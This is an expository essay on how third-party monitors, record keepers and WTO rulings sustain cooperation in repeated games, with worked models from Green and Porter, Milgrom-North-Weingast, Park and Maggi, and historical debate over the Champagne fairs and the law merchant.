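# Third-party monitors that sustain cooperation by revealing cheating

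## What does a monitor add to a promise that nobody can enforce?

A third-party monitor is an outsider to an agreement that observes or records what the parties do and reports it, but doesn't punish anyone. Credit bureaus do this for lenders, and international inspectors do it for states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Such monitors matter most where no court can make the parties keep their word, as between governments or members of an illegal cartel. A promise there holds only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it, given how the others will respond to a breach. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help work out when a promise is self-enforcing. The relevant branch is the theory of repeated games, which models the same kind of interaction happening again and again, so that how a party acts now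 can affect how others treat it later.

### Why a promise can hold without enforcement

The standard model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each choose whether to cooperate by keeping their agreement or to cheat. If both cooperate, each gets a payoff of 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other party gets −1. If both cheat, each gets 0. *Lecture 15* of an MIT game theory course (Ozdaglar, 2010) uses the same numbers. A party gets one unit more by cheating whatever the other does, since it gets 2 instead of 1 against a cooperator and 0 instead of −1 against a cheater. So if the parties meet only once, mutual cheating is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither party would gain by switching alone. Both end up with 0 when they could have had 1, and a promise made beforehand doesn't change any of these payoffs.

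Now suppose the parties meet repeatedly, with no known last round. If they knew which round was last, they would cheat in it because they would have no future cooperation to lose. Expecting that, they would also cheat in the round before, and so on back to the first. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a party puts on the next round relative to this one. Impatience lowers δ, and so does any chance that the relationship will end. If rounds are a year apart, a party that values next year as much as this one but sees a 10% chance that dealings will stop in between has a δ of 0.9.

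Repetition lets the parties respond to cheating. A trigger strategy is a plan to cooperate until a stated signal appears and then to punish, either for a set time or forever. In the harshest version, called grim trigger, a single act of cheating ends cooperation permanently. Suppose each party sees perfectly what the other did. A party that always cooperates gets 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). A party that cheats gets 2 now and 0 ever after. Cooperating is at least as good as cheating if 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 1/2.

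The threat is credible because once each party expects the other to cheat, cheating is its best reply, so carrying out the threat requires no sacrifice. A high δ makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If two parties expect each other to cheat from the start, cheating forever is also an equilibrium, however patient they are.

### Who sees what

All of this assumed that cheating is visible. If nobody can see it, nobody can respond to it later, and the parties face the one-shot game every time they meet. In most real agreements, the parties see only noisy signals of what others did, which theorists call imperfect monitoring.

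Who receives the signal matters a great deal. All parties see a public signal and know the others see it, while a private signal reaches only one party. *Lectures 5–6*, by the economist Alexander Wolitzky (2024) for another MIT course, illustrates the difference with firms in a market. Firms that choose how much to produce all observe the same market price, which is a public signal of total output. Firms that choose their own prices observe only their own sales, so each has to guess whether a bad month came from a rival's secret discount or from weak demand.

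Two good private signals can do far worse than one good public signal. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 8*, gives an example with two periods. The parties first play a prisoner's dilemma in which cheating a cooperator brings one extra unit. In the second period, each picks "good" or "bad", and they get 3 each if both pick good, 1 each if both pick bad, and nothing if their choices differ. The natural plan is to pick good after cooperation and bad after cheating, since losing two units later outweighs gaining one now. This plan sustains cooperation if the parties share a sufficiently accurate public signal.

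If each party instead receives its own signal, with independent errors, the plan fails. A party that cooperated and receives a signal of cheating will conclude that the signal is an error, because in the proposed equilibrium its partner never cheats. The partner doesn't know about the error and will most likely pick good, so the party picks good as well. But then nobody acts on signals of cheating, so cheating goes unpunished and both parties cheat in the first period. Wolitzky shows that this happens however rare the errors are, in any equilibrium where each party has a single best choice. Theorists have found ways around the result, for instance by having the parties randomise, but he describes those constructions as delicate.

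A monitor that announces its findings to everyone removes this difficulty, even if its information is no better than the parties' own. Each party can act on the announcement because it knows the other has heard it too.

### Informing, recommending, judging, punishing

Third parties do several jobs, and one organisation often does more than one of them. *On Modes of Economic Governance* (Dixit 2001) separates two of these jobs by inventing a character for each. "Info" keeps track of who has cheated and tells a customer whether their next trading partner has cheated before, and the customer decides how to respond. "Enfo" punishes anyone who cheats a customer. Dixit borrows a real case from Diego Gambetta's study of the Sicilian mafia, in which a cattle-breeder and a butcher, each expecting the other to cheat, both pay a man called Peppe. Peppe took a 2% commission when he mainly sold information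 and a higher one when he also guaranteed quality and payment.

Dixit's model suggests why the guarantee costs more. Fear of Enfo deters cheating directly, but a customer of Info stays honest only while future honest trade is worth more than one successful fraud, so Info has to keep its fee low enough to leave the customer a share of the gains.

In game theory, a mediator is a third party that recommends actions to the players, which is a different job from monitoring them. *Multistage Games with Communication* (Myerson, 1986) studies what a central mediator can achieve when players interact over several stages. *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021) describes the basic arrangement, in which each player reports private information to the mediator and receives a recommended action. A mediator may therefore keep the players uninformed about one another, which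 is the opposite of publishing what it learns.

A judge decides whether conduct broke a rule, for example whether a storm excuses a late shipment. Somebody has to settle that before anyone can say that cheating occurred, and a judge can settle it without any power to punish the loser. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) made famous the private judges of medieval trade, who both judged disputes and kept traders informed.

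A third-party monitor in the strict sense only provides information. It can affect conduct only by changing what the parties know, and so how they treat each other afterwards.

### An alarm that is sometimes wrong

*On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) models a monitor for firms that have agreed to tell one another about breaches of their computer security. Each firm is tempted to hide its own breaches. An independent body, which could be a government office or a research group, assesses whether each firm has disclosed fully and publishes the result. The quality of its assessments depends on how likely it is to catch a firm that conceals something and how likely it is to wrongly accuse an honest one.

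The same two numbers apply to the prisoner's dilemma above. In each period, the monitor either publishes an alarm or stays silent. It publishes an alarm with probability d (the detection probability) if someone cheated, and with probability e (the false-alarm rate) if everyone complied. The parties see only whether there was an alarm, and they agree to end cooperation forever after the first one.

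Let V be the value to one party of an agreement in which no alarm has yet sounded. A cooperating party gets 1 now, and the agreement survives into the next period with probability 1 − e:

V = 1 + δ(1 − e)V, so V = 1/(1 − δ(1 − e)).

A party that cheats once gets 2 now, and the agreement survives with probability 1 − d. Its value is 2 + δ(1 − d)V. Cooperation holds if V is at least as large:

V ≥ 2 + δ(1 − d)V.

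Putting in the expression for V and multiplying out gives 1 − δ(1 − d) ≥ 2 − 2δ(1 − e), which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1/(1 + d − 2e).

With a perfect monitor (d = 1 and e = 0), the threshold returns to 1/2. It rises as the monitor gets worse, and when d is no more than twice e it reaches 1, so no degree of patience is enough. False alarms raise the threshold because they make honesty a weaker protection against an alarm and shorten the agreement's expected life, which leaves a cheat with less to lose. Wolitzky derives the corresponding condition for slightly different payoffs.

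The table compares two monitors at δ = 0.9. It shows average payoffs per period, on a scale where unbroken cooperation is worth 1 and permanent cheating is worth 0.

| | Poor monitor | Good monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Detection probability d | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| False-alarm rate e | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Lowest δ that sustains cooperation | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Average payoff if an alarm ends cooperation for ever | 0.69 | 0.92 |
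| Shortest punishment that still deters | 4 periods | 2 periods |
| Average payoff with that punishment | 0.87 | 0.98 |

Both monitors clear the threshold comfortably. Nobody ever cheats under either one, so they are equally effective as deterrents. The gap between 0.69 and 0.92 comes entirely from false alarms, which end the agreement after 20 periods on average with the poor monitor and after 100 with the good one.

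### Punishment when nobody has cheated

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) shows that punishments must sometimes fall on parties who all kept their word. The paper models a cartel whose members promise to hold back output to keep prices high. No firm can see how much the others produce. They all see the market price, but it can fall either because a firm cheated or because demand was weak. The firms agree on a trigger price, and when the market price falls below it, they all go back to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume the cartel.

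In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, but price wars still break out whenever demand is low enough. The firms know that demand was the cause, but they go through with the punishment because if a low price brought no reaction, overproducing would carry no risk, and the promise to hold back output would no longer be worth keeping. Green and Porter thought that American rail freight in the 1880s fitted the model. With figures close to Porter's estimates for that industry, the price has a 2.5% chance each week of setting off a price war, a war lasts ten weeks, and there is about one a year. On Green and Porter's account, such episodes can be part of what sustains a working cartel, though observers had usually taken them as evidence that one was breaking down.

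A monitor's alarm plays the part of the low price, and the parties face the same awkward duty to respond to it. What they can choose is how hard. Suppose that an alarm suspends cooperation for T periods, after which the parties start afresh. The same steps as before give the condition

δ(d − 2e)(1 − δᵀ) ≥ 1 − δ.

With the poor monitor at δ = 0.9, the term 1 − δᵀ has to reach 0.278. Three periods of punishment give only 0.271, so four are needed, which give 0.344. With the good monitor, the term has to reach only 0.126, and two periods are enough, because a shorter punishment can deter a cheat who will probably be caught.

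Better information therefore permits milder punishment, which reduces the harm from the remaining false alarms. The table shows that milder punishment also helps parties with a bad monitor. Replacing permanent punishment with four periods raises their average payoff from 0.69 to 0.87, most of the way to what a good monitor achieves when the parties overreact to it. Kandori (1992), in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, proved a related general result, that a more informative signal enlarges the set of payoffs that equilibria can reach.

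Greater patience does not recover the remaining loss. The parties can tune punishments more finely than whole periods allow by using a public lottery to decide whether an alarm ends cooperation. Wolitzky shows that this is the best they can do as long as both always act alike. With the payoffs used here, his formula gives an average of 1 − e/(d − e), or 0.89 for the poor monitor and 0.99 for the good one. This average does not depend on the discount factor, because more patient parties need a smaller chance of breakdown to keep them honest but lose more from each breakdown, and the two effects cancel.

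The rest of the loss arises because the alarm doesn't identify the cheater. The parties can respond only by ending cooperation, which hurts the innocent along with the guilty. Suppose instead that the monitor publishes a separate finding on each party, with the same error rates. Wolitzky shows that the accused party can then pay the other a fine, and cooperation ends only if someone refuses to pay. Cheating gains one unit and raises the chance of a fine from e to d, so a fine of 1/(d − e) is just enough to deter it. That is about 2.2 units with the poor monitor and 1.1 with the good one, while refusing to pay would forfeit future cooperation worth 9 units at δ = 0.9. False accusations still occur, but the money stays between the two parties and evens out over time. Naghizadeh and Liu's firms can do something similar without money, by shifting future benefits from the accused firm to the other.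 With fines, even the poor monitor supports an average payoff of 1, which is more than the good monitor can support with an alarm that doesn't identify the cheater.

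## How can a record keeper with no power to punish keep traders honest?

Fines between two parties work because the two expect to keep dealing with each other. Medieval merchants often traded with strangers they would never see again. A merchant could sell bad cloth at a fair and go home without losing any future business he had counted on. Milgrom and colleagues asked how such traders could trust each other when no state could force a cheat in another country to pay. In their model, a single record keeper can't seize goods or jail anyone, but he gives traders just enough information to discipline each other.

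### Full information and none

Each trade in the model is the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, but with two payoffs as variables. A trader who cheats an honest partner gets α, which is more than 1, and the partner loses β. The earlier example had α = 2 and β = 1. Traders change partners every period.

Theorem 1 covers a community in which everyone knows everyone's record. The traders deal honestly, except that a trader in good standing cheats any partner who broke the rules in the previous period. The rule-breaker has to stay honest while he is cheated, and then he is back in good standing.

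Cheating therefore brings α instead of 1 today and −β instead of 1 next time, so a trader gains nothing by it if δ(1 + β) ≥ α − 1. A trader who has cheated must also be willing to take his punishment rather than cheat again. If he takes it, he loses β now and gets 1 next time, whereas if he cheats again, he gets 0 now and loses β next time, so taking it is at least as good if δ(1 + β) ≥ β. When δ meets both conditions, honesty is an equilibrium however the traders are matched. With α = 2 and β = 1, both conditions become δ ≥ 1/2, which is also the threshold for two permanent partners under grim trigger. The threat deters a trader just as well if he will never meet his victim again, as long as his next partner knows what he did.

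In Theorem 2, traders now know only their own past trades, and they meet on what economists call the Townsend turnpike, two endless lines of people walking past each other in opposite directions. Nobody meets the same person twice. Anyone a trader cheats walks on towards the people behind that trader, so his later partners can never learn of it, even indirectly. Nothing he does today can change how they treat him, so in every equilibrium all traders cheat at every opportunity, however patient they are.

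The turnpike is an extreme case, and ignorance alone doesn't rule out cooperation. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, gives an example of a community that stays honest through contagion, although each member knows only what has happened to him. A trader who meets a cheat starts cheating everyone, his victims do the same, and the cheating spreads until it reaches the person who started it. Fear of setting this off keeps people honest. Milgrom and colleagues, who knew of the idea from Kandori's doctoral thesis, repeat his warning that such a system is "brittle", since even a minor disturbance can make honest trade collapse. Glenn Ellison developed more robust versions in 1994. Contagion also makes the whole community suffer for one person's offence. Kandori's second result is closer to a record keeper. If each trader carries a label that is revised by a fixed rule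 after each trade, the community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome.

### The law merchant's game

The record keeper in the model, whom Milgrom and colleagues call the law merchant, judges disputes and keeps a list of unpaid judgments. Each period has six steps.

1. Each trader may pay Q to ask the law merchant whether the partner has any unpaid judgments. Both partners learn who asked and what the answer was.
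2. They trade, each honestly or not.
3. A trader who asked in step 1 may appeal to the law merchant, at a cost of C.
4. If the appellant was honest and the partner cheated, the law merchant awards the appellant damages of J. The model assumes that he always judges correctly.
5. The loser either pays, at a cost to himself of f(J), or refuses, which costs nothing. Transferring wealth may use some of it up, so f(J) is at least as large as J.
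6. The law merchant permanently records any judgment that the loser has not paid.

In the proposed equilibrium, every trader with a clean record asks the record keeper about his partner. If both have asked and both are clean, they trade honestly. Otherwise each plays "cheat", which here can stand for refusing to deal. Victims of cheating appeal to the record keeper, and traders who lose pay the judgment unless they already have an unpaid one. Each of these actions is costly, so the equilibrium holds only if traders have a reason to take them.

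A trader who loses a dispute and pays the judgment gives up f(J) once and keeps trading, which is worth 1 − Q in every later period. If he refuses, he gets nothing from then on, because nobody will deal with him. He therefore pays if f(J) ≤ (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ). The law merchant has no other leverage, so he can't get more out of a trader than continued access to trade is worth.

The victim has to spend C on an appeal, and without damages he would have no reason to, because his loss is in the past and a warning would help only other people. Damages of at least C give him a reason to complain. Cheats would fear being on a blacklist just as much if there were no damages, but no victim would pay to put them on it.

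Honesty needs f(J) ≥ α − 1, so that a cheat who expects to pay the judgment gains nothing by cheating.

Getting traders to ask about a partner's record is harder. Records deter cheating only if traders ask about them, but the benefit of asking goes mostly to others, and only the current partner would know if a trader didn't ask. The model gives each trader a private reason to ask by allowing only those who have asked to appeal. If a partner sees that a trader hasn't asked, he can cheat him without facing a judgment. A trader who doesn't ask saves Q but loses a trade worth 1, so he asks whenever Q is no more than 1, which the other conditions already guarantee.

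A trader loses nothing by refusing to deal with someone who has an unpaid judgment, just as he loses nothing by carrying out the punishment in grim trigger. Someone who ignored one judgment would ignore a second, so any partner should expect him to cheat.

Theorem 3 puts these conditions together. The strategy is an equilibrium if and only if

(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)].

The judgment must be large enough to deter cheating and to make victims complain, but small enough that the loser would rather pay it than give up trading. When these conditions hold, each trader averages 1 − Q per period. Nobody cheats, so nobody appeals or pays damages, and the only cost is the query fee, Q.

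If appeals cost little and α = 2, as in the earlier example, some J satisfies the condition when δ ≥ 1/(2 − Q). With no query fee, the threshold is 1/2, the same as if everyone knew everything. A query fee of half the profit from an honest trade raises it to 2/3.

### A worked case, with a correction

Milgrom and colleagues give three numerical examples in which the system works. In each, half of any wealth paid as damages is lost in transfer, so f(J) = 2J. The table shows both sides of the condition and the judgment that falls between them.

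| Q | C | α | δ | Most a loser would pay | Least that deters cheating and brings appeals | Judgment J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.02 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 3 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.33 | 3 | 7 | 0.90 | 6.03 | 6 | 3 |

In the last row, cheating earns seven times as much as honest trade, a query costs a third of the profit, and an appeal costs three times the profit. A loser who pays keeps a future worth 0.67 × 0.9/0.1 = 6.03. The gain from cheating is 7 − 1 = 6, and f(C) is 2 × 3 = 6. So f(J) has to lie between 6 and 6.03, which makes J equal to 3.

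The paper's table gives the judgment as 6, but this figure can only be f(J), the loser's cost, not J as the model defines it. A judgment of 6 would cost the loser 12, and he would give up trading rather than pay. A judgment that large would need a δ of about 0.95. The figures in the other two rows, 1 and 2, are also the loser's cost, which is twice the correct J. The error doesn't affect the theorem or the paper's conclusion that these parameters work.

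Getting J right changes what happens to the victim. Of the 6 that the cheat gives up, 3 is lost in the transfer and 3 reaches the victim. That exactly covers the cost of the appeal, so the system deters cheating without compensating the victim for the original loss, which must be more than 5 with these payoffs.

The row also shows that the system can fail because of costs that nobody ever pays. If C rose from 3 to 4, f(C) would be 8 and no judgment could satisfy the condition. Victims would stop complaining, and cheats would have nothing to fear. Transfer losses have a similar effect, and Milgrom and colleagues expect them to be high where traders live far apart or hold their wealth in land, fixed equipment or family connections.

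In *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, Almendares (2025) considers Milgrom and colleagues' most valuable result to be how little information traders need. Knowing only that a partner cheated last time wouldn't be enough, because he might have been punishing a cheat. Milgrom and colleagues cite Kandori's finding that traders would need at least two periods of each partner's history. With the law merchant, they need to know only whether the partner has an unpaid judgment, and a trader can keep his record clean by paying any judgment against him. Almendares contrasts this with blockchains, shared digital ledgers that can expose every transaction ever made, which he regards as far more information than cooperation needs.

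The system depends on the judge, known as the law merchant. The main model assumes that he never errs or lies, although the paper also considers one who demands bribes. The model also has only one trading centre, and Milgrom and colleagues consider it a weakness that they can't explain how news of a cheat reached another town.

### Who judged disputes at the Champagne fairs?

The main historical example in the paper is the fairs of Champagne, a county east of Paris. Six fairs a year rotated among four towns. For much of the thirteenth century they were the centre of European trade, where Flemish and French merchants sold cloth to Italians who brought spices and luxuries. According to Milgrom and colleagues, no one could seize the goods of a merchant who broke a promise after the fair had closed, so the judges needed another way to enforce their decisions.

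Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, re-examined the evidence and found many public judges but "no private judges". The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts, with a tribunal called the Jours de Troyes at the top. By the 1170s they had also appointed fair-wardens, the officials whom Edwards and Ogilvie take to be the earlier paper's private judges. By the 1220s the wardens were holding court throughout each fair, and by the 1260s they could confiscate goods, impose fines and jail people. Litigants could appeal the wardens' decisions to higher state courts, as the city of Milan did in 1296.

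Merchants also used town and church courts. In 1278, a Florentine merchant appeared before the mayor's court in Provins to declare that he had received payment of a debt. A priory in the same town had jurisdiction for the first week of the autumn fair, and its court attracted so much business that it customarily sat until midnight on the last day.

These courts seriously weaken the example, because traders have little reason to pay for information about strangers if a court can make the strangers pay. But a court could jail only those within its reach, and the main problem in the model is the merchant who has already left. After about 1260, the wardens wrote to the authorities where such a debtor was living. If at least three letters failed, they could threaten to ban all merchants under that jurisdiction from the fairs. Around 1300 they tried to collect a debt from a Florentine in London,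 and when the mayor decided that the man owed nothing, they threatened to ban London's merchants. Foreign authorities often stalled or refused, but creditors kept paying for the procedure, so they must have expected some benefit.

Edwards and Ogilvie found no use of these bans to enforce merchants' contracts during the fairs' first eighty years of dominance, from about 1180 to 1260. Their suggested explanation for what kept debtors honest in that period is close to the model. A merchant who defaulted and left could escape the courts only by staying away from the fairs for good, so he paid as long as future trade there was worth more than the debt. This is the left-hand side of the condition in Theorem 3. In the model, though, other merchants make the cheat's return unprofitable by looking him up and refusing to deal with him. In Champagne, the count's officers would have been waiting for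 him, so the other merchants didn't need to know he had cheated.

Milgrom and colleagues acknowledge that merchants at the fairs did not have to make queries. The authorities controlled entry and jailed anyone they caught cheating, so a merchant could presume that anyone he met inside was in good standing. This gave him the same information as a query, but an authority that can bar merchants from a market and jail them has the power to punish, which the model's law merchant lacks.

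The economist Avner Greif explains the fairs differently, through what he calls the community responsibility system. In this system, if a merchant defaulted, the creditor's town would seize the goods of everyone from the defaulter's town, which gave each town a reason to discipline its own people. Edwards and Ogilvie reject this explanation as well. Most merchants at the fairs never had a community court there, and the Italians and Provençals who did began to appoint consuls only around 1245. The wardens did impose collective bans, but they were public officials, and the London case shows that they targeted the jurisdiction that had refused to act, even when the debtor came from elsewhere.

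### Was there a law merchant at all?

"Law merchant" is also the name of a body of law. Benson (2010) describes it as customary law that merchants produced, judged and enforced privately. He says it governed virtually all commerce in Europe and the Middle East by the end of the eleventh century. Milgrom and colleagues made a similar statement about Europe, relying on his earlier work.

Legal historians have largely rejected this picture. Kadens (2012), in *The Myth of the Customary Law Merchant*, argues that the most widespread commercial rules came from contracts and statutes. Customs differed from place to place and usually changed when people tried to adopt them elsewhere. Trade wasn't hampered, because brokers and other intermediaries helped foreign merchants deal with local practice. In *The Medieval Law Merchant* (2015), she adds that local governments protected merchants' legal rights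 well enough that they had little need for a special law. According to Sachs (2012), in *Conflict Resolution at a Medieval English Fair*, merchants in England often took their disputes to the fair courts, which were local courts of general jurisdiction with formal procedures and traditional methods of proof.

The model requires only a judge whose findings people accept, not a uniform code. But the same research undermines the idea that merchants had to build their own institutions because there were no public ones.

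In *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions*, Masten and Prüfer (2014) try to explain why merchants might rely on each other at one time and on courts at another. In their model, traders sit around a circle, and the distance between two of them stands for differences in location, knowledge or skill. Traders who are close together meet more often and hear more about each other. If a trader cheats, his next partner may have heard about it and refuse to deal with him. Courts can take a cheat's money by force, but they cost money to use and understand less about the trade. Reputation therefore tends to work for modest deals between close traders, and courts for deals large enough to justify a lawsuit.

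Having both courts and boycotts can help where courts are weak, because a cheat faces damages as well as lost trade. But good courts weaken boycotts. A trader who knows that a partner cheated last time may deal with him anyway if a court will protect the new deal, so the cheat loses less when others learn what he did.

Masten and Prüfer use this to explain the rise and decline of merchant courts. The largest trading ships carried less than 75 tons in the early Middle Ages, about twice that by 1200, and at least 500 tons by 1600. Cheaper and safer transport at first increased trade among a fairly stable group of merchants, which suited enforcement by reputation. Later it spread trade over so many goods and ports that merchants dealt with people they knew little about, and state courts took over. In China and India, where merchant ships stayed much smaller, merchant networks went on enforcing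 deals for centuries under comparatively strong states. This counts against the common view that merchants police themselves only when the state is too weak to do it. Milgrom and colleagues explained the change in Europe more simply, by arguing that a court that can seize property saves every trader the cost of a query in every period.

Masten and Prüfer's sequence doesn't fit Champagne well, since the count's wardens were there before the fairs peaked. They also accept that merchant courts existed and were closer to community enforcement than state courts were, which is part of what the historians dispute. Even so, they found "surprisingly thin documentary support" for the claim that fear of ostracism made merchants obey those courts. They point out that a threat that always works would rarely be carried out and might leave few records.

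The model predicts that the list of unpaid judgments will be empty, but also that every trader will make a query before every deal. Such a routine practice should have left some trace. If the records show neither queries nor boycotts, the simplest explanation is that the system didn't exist.

### If the model stands and the example falls

Milgrom and colleagues call their model "a stylization, not set in a particular locality at a particular date". Its theorems follow from its assumptions, so they hold regardless of what happened at the Champagne fairs. But the history matters for the paper's statement that many of the model's key features matched practices at the fairs, and for later writers' claim that the fairs prove large-scale trade can do without public courts.

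Theorem 3 remains useful as a checklist for any proposed system of this kind: whether people consult the record, what they lose if they don't, whether the victim gains enough to come forward, and whether staying in the group is worth more to the offender than the penalty. A reputation system with perfect records can still fail on any one of these.

The fairs are no longer evidence that such a system ever supported a large volume of trade without coercion behind it, though Edwards and Ogilvie think it very likely that reputation mattered there. The paper's other historical model, the notary who recorded contracts but had no authority to enforce them, has a similar problem. Creditors at the fairs could bring notarized debts to the wardens, so the record may have been valuable mainly as evidence for a court.

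The Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Mediterranean, are a better historical candidate. They relied on overseas agents who could easily have stolen from them. Greif argues that the merchants punished cheating collectively, so an agent who cheated one of them lost the business of the others too. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, cite these arrangements as a prominent example of cooperation within a community. However, the traders had no central record keeper and passed information among themselves, so the case is closer to Theorem 1 than to Theorem 3. Greif's account is also disputed, and he defended it against Edwards and Ogilvie in a 2008 reply.

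His work on merchant guilds exposes a weakness in the law merchant model. A ruler strong enough to protect foreign merchants is also strong enough to rob them. In January 1297 the French crown, which had taken over Champagne in 1285, arrested the Flemish merchants at the Lagny fair and sold their goods. Tax revenue from the other five fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9. In *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) argue that guilds arose so that rulers could credibly promise not to rob foreign merchants. If a ruler mistreated some merchants, the guild could organise an embargo by all of them.

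Such an embargo is much harder to keep up than a boycott in the law merchant's game. A trader in that game gives up nothing by avoiding a known cheat, who would only cheat him again. But a merchant who breaks an embargo may do very well, because the ruler can offer him excellent terms. Greif and colleagues therefore thought that guilds needed a way to force their own members to comply. In *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, von der Fehr and Harbord (2011) reply that guilds needed the ability to restrict their membership, not internal enforcement. On either account, telling every merchant what the ruler had done would not have been enough to sustain the embargo.

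## What does a public verdict add when the parties have their own evidence?

Unlike merchants at a fair, governments that trade with one another deal with the same partners every year, and each has its own evidence of what the others are doing. They often disagree about what that evidence shows. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which has overseen the main global agreement on trade barriers since 1995, runs a procedure for settling such disagreements. A government that suspects a violation must first hold talks with the other side. If the talks fail, a panel of experts hears the case and publishes a ruling, which the loser can appeal to a standing tribunal called the Appellate Body. A loser that still doesn't comply may face higher tariffs from the government that complained.

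The WTO does not punish governments itself. *How Do the Third Parties Contribute to WTO Dispute Resolution?* points out that its panels also have no power to investigate, so they depend mainly on what the disputing governments submit. A panel may therefore know no more than the two governments already did. Economists have found that its ruling could still support cooperation by giving both governments the same signal to act on and by informing countries that had no part in the dispute.

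### When each side has only its own evidence

*Enforcing International Trade Agreements with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Park 2009) models two equal countries that have agreed to keep trade barriers low. Each can protect its producers openly with a tariff or secretly by other means, such as an informal mix of consumption taxes and production subsidies that has the same effect as a tariff. Each country sees how well it is doing from trade, which gives it a noisy private signal of whether the other is cheating. The errors in the two signals are independent.

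As in Wolitzky's two-period example, each country has reason to dismiss a bad signal as an error, but Park finds a way to make the country act on it. A country punishes openly by imposing the tariff that suits it best. It profits for one period because the other country hasn't responded yet. Both countries then lose from a tariff war, in which they keep tariffs high for a while.

The war must last just long enough for its losses to equal the gain from the opening tariff. A government that dismisses a bad signal expects the same result from starting a war as it would after a good signal. If it expected to gain, it would start a war whatever the signal, and if it expected to lose, it never would. Its decision can therefore depend on the signal only if it is indifferent between starting a war and not starting one.

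The payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma show how tightly this limits the length of a tariff war. Suppose that δ is 0.9 and that each country has a 1% chance of wrongly seeing cheating. The opening tariff brings 2 instead of 1. Cooperation is worth 9.7 in total by Park's formula, and the war has to reduce that by one unit. This takes one period of high tariffs and a 16% chance of a second. A three-period war would reduce it by more than two units, so no country would start one, and the threat of one would not deter cheating. With no war at all, each country would impose its tariff at every opportunity.

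A further condition is that each country loses twice as much when both start a war at once. Otherwise a country could cheat in secret, start a war itself before the other side retaliated, and suffer little for it.

Private evidence fails completely in two situations that Park describes. In the first, governments can match each other's tariffs almost immediately, so a government gains nothing by raising its tariff first, and no tariff war is worth starting, however long or short. In the second, one country is so small that it can't move world prices. It gains almost nothing from a tariff, so it would never punish a large partner, however strong its evidence.

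### What changes when a third party decides

Park then adds a WTO that sees the same signals as the two countries. It uses the signal each country received to decide whether that country should punish the other. Park doesn't let it combine the signals into better evidence, because he wants to isolate the effect of a ruling.

This WTO gains nothing from a tariff, so it has no reason to misreport. The countries can also check each other's obedience. Neither could tell whether the other had honestly reported a private signal, but both can tell, one period later, whether the other did what the ruling told it to do. A country that ignores a ruling risks a permanent tariff war or a return to the less profitable system of private evidence. Nobody has to be indifferent any more, so the countries can choose whatever punishment works best. (Since it tells countries when to act, this WTO is partly a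 mediator in the sense defined earlier, but its instruction conveys only its finding.)

If complying countries are punished by mistake rarely enough, the best punishment is short and one-sided. The complaining country imposes its tariff for one period while the accused keeps its market open, and then cooperation resumes. This works rather like the fines discussed earlier, because the complainant gains part of what the accused loses. The scheme is best when the chance of punishment in each period is below 25% if δ is 0.5, and Park's formula puts the limit at 13% if δ is 0.9. Countries relying on private evidence could never use it, because each would always claim to have seen cheating.

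If the chance of punishment is above a second limit, which lies between a third and a half, the best scheme is a permanent tariff war after the first adverse ruling. Park calls this surprising, because avoiding such a war is the main reason to cooperate. He explains that countries can deter cheating either by punishing on weaker evidence or by punishing for longer. Punishing on weaker evidence is more effective when mistakes are rare, but longer punishment becomes more effective as mistakes become common.

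Park compared the best schemes with and without the ruling in a numerical example with a δ of 0.5. The ruling added a lot when the signals were fairly accurate and almost nothing when they were noisy. Accurate evidence makes mild punishment possible, but countries that must rely on private signals can't take advantage of this. They have to fight a fairly long trade war whenever they punish, so they tolerate more hidden protection to avoid one. With rulings, they punish more often and less severely, and hidden barriers fall. The example uses one simple form for the signals, although Park got similar results with another.

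### Informing countries that were not cheated

In *The Role of Multilateral Institutions in International Trade Cooperation*, Maggi (1999) instead assumes that the victim knows a partner has cheated but other countries do not. Those countries may not notice a safety rule designed to keep out one country's goods, or they may see a new tariff but be unable to tell whether it meets the conditions for emergency protection. A WTO that verifies and publishes violations lets them join in punishing the cheater.

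In Maggi's basic model, punishment by more countries doesn't deter more cheating if the two countries in every pair are equally powerful. A government that will lose the cooperation of two partners for cheating one of them may as well cheat both. It then gains twice as much and loses twice as much, so the temptation is no easier to resist than if only the cheated partner punished it.

This changes when one country in a pair is more powerful, meaning that it would lose less than the other, or even gain, from a trade war between them. Maggi gives an extreme example with three countries, in which A buys only from B, B only from C, and C only from A. If A taxes B's goods, B can't retaliate because it buys nothing from A. Each country can exploit its supplier this way, so no agreement between pairs will hold. But C buys from A, so if C learns what A has done, it can tax A's goods.

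Let G be what a country gains per period by raising its tariff on its supplier, and L what it loses per period when its own customer raises a tariff in return. A cheat gains G now. In every later period it loses L but still gains G. Honesty is therefore at least as good if

G ≤ (L − G)δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to G ≤ δL.

B could instead pay A to keep its market open, but nobody can enforce that promise either. If B pays Y per period, it saves Y by stopping and then loses L − Y in every later period, so by the same algebra Y can't exceed δL. A keeps its market open only if G ≤ δY, so payments can work only if G ≤ δ²L. With a δ of 0.9, informed outsiders can deter A from cheating when the temptation is as large as 90% of L, while payments can do so only up to 81%.

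Informing outsiders can help even when all countries are equally powerful. Maggi points out that a country shut out of one market may sell more in another. A boycott by the victim alone then does less than half the harm of a boycott by two countries.

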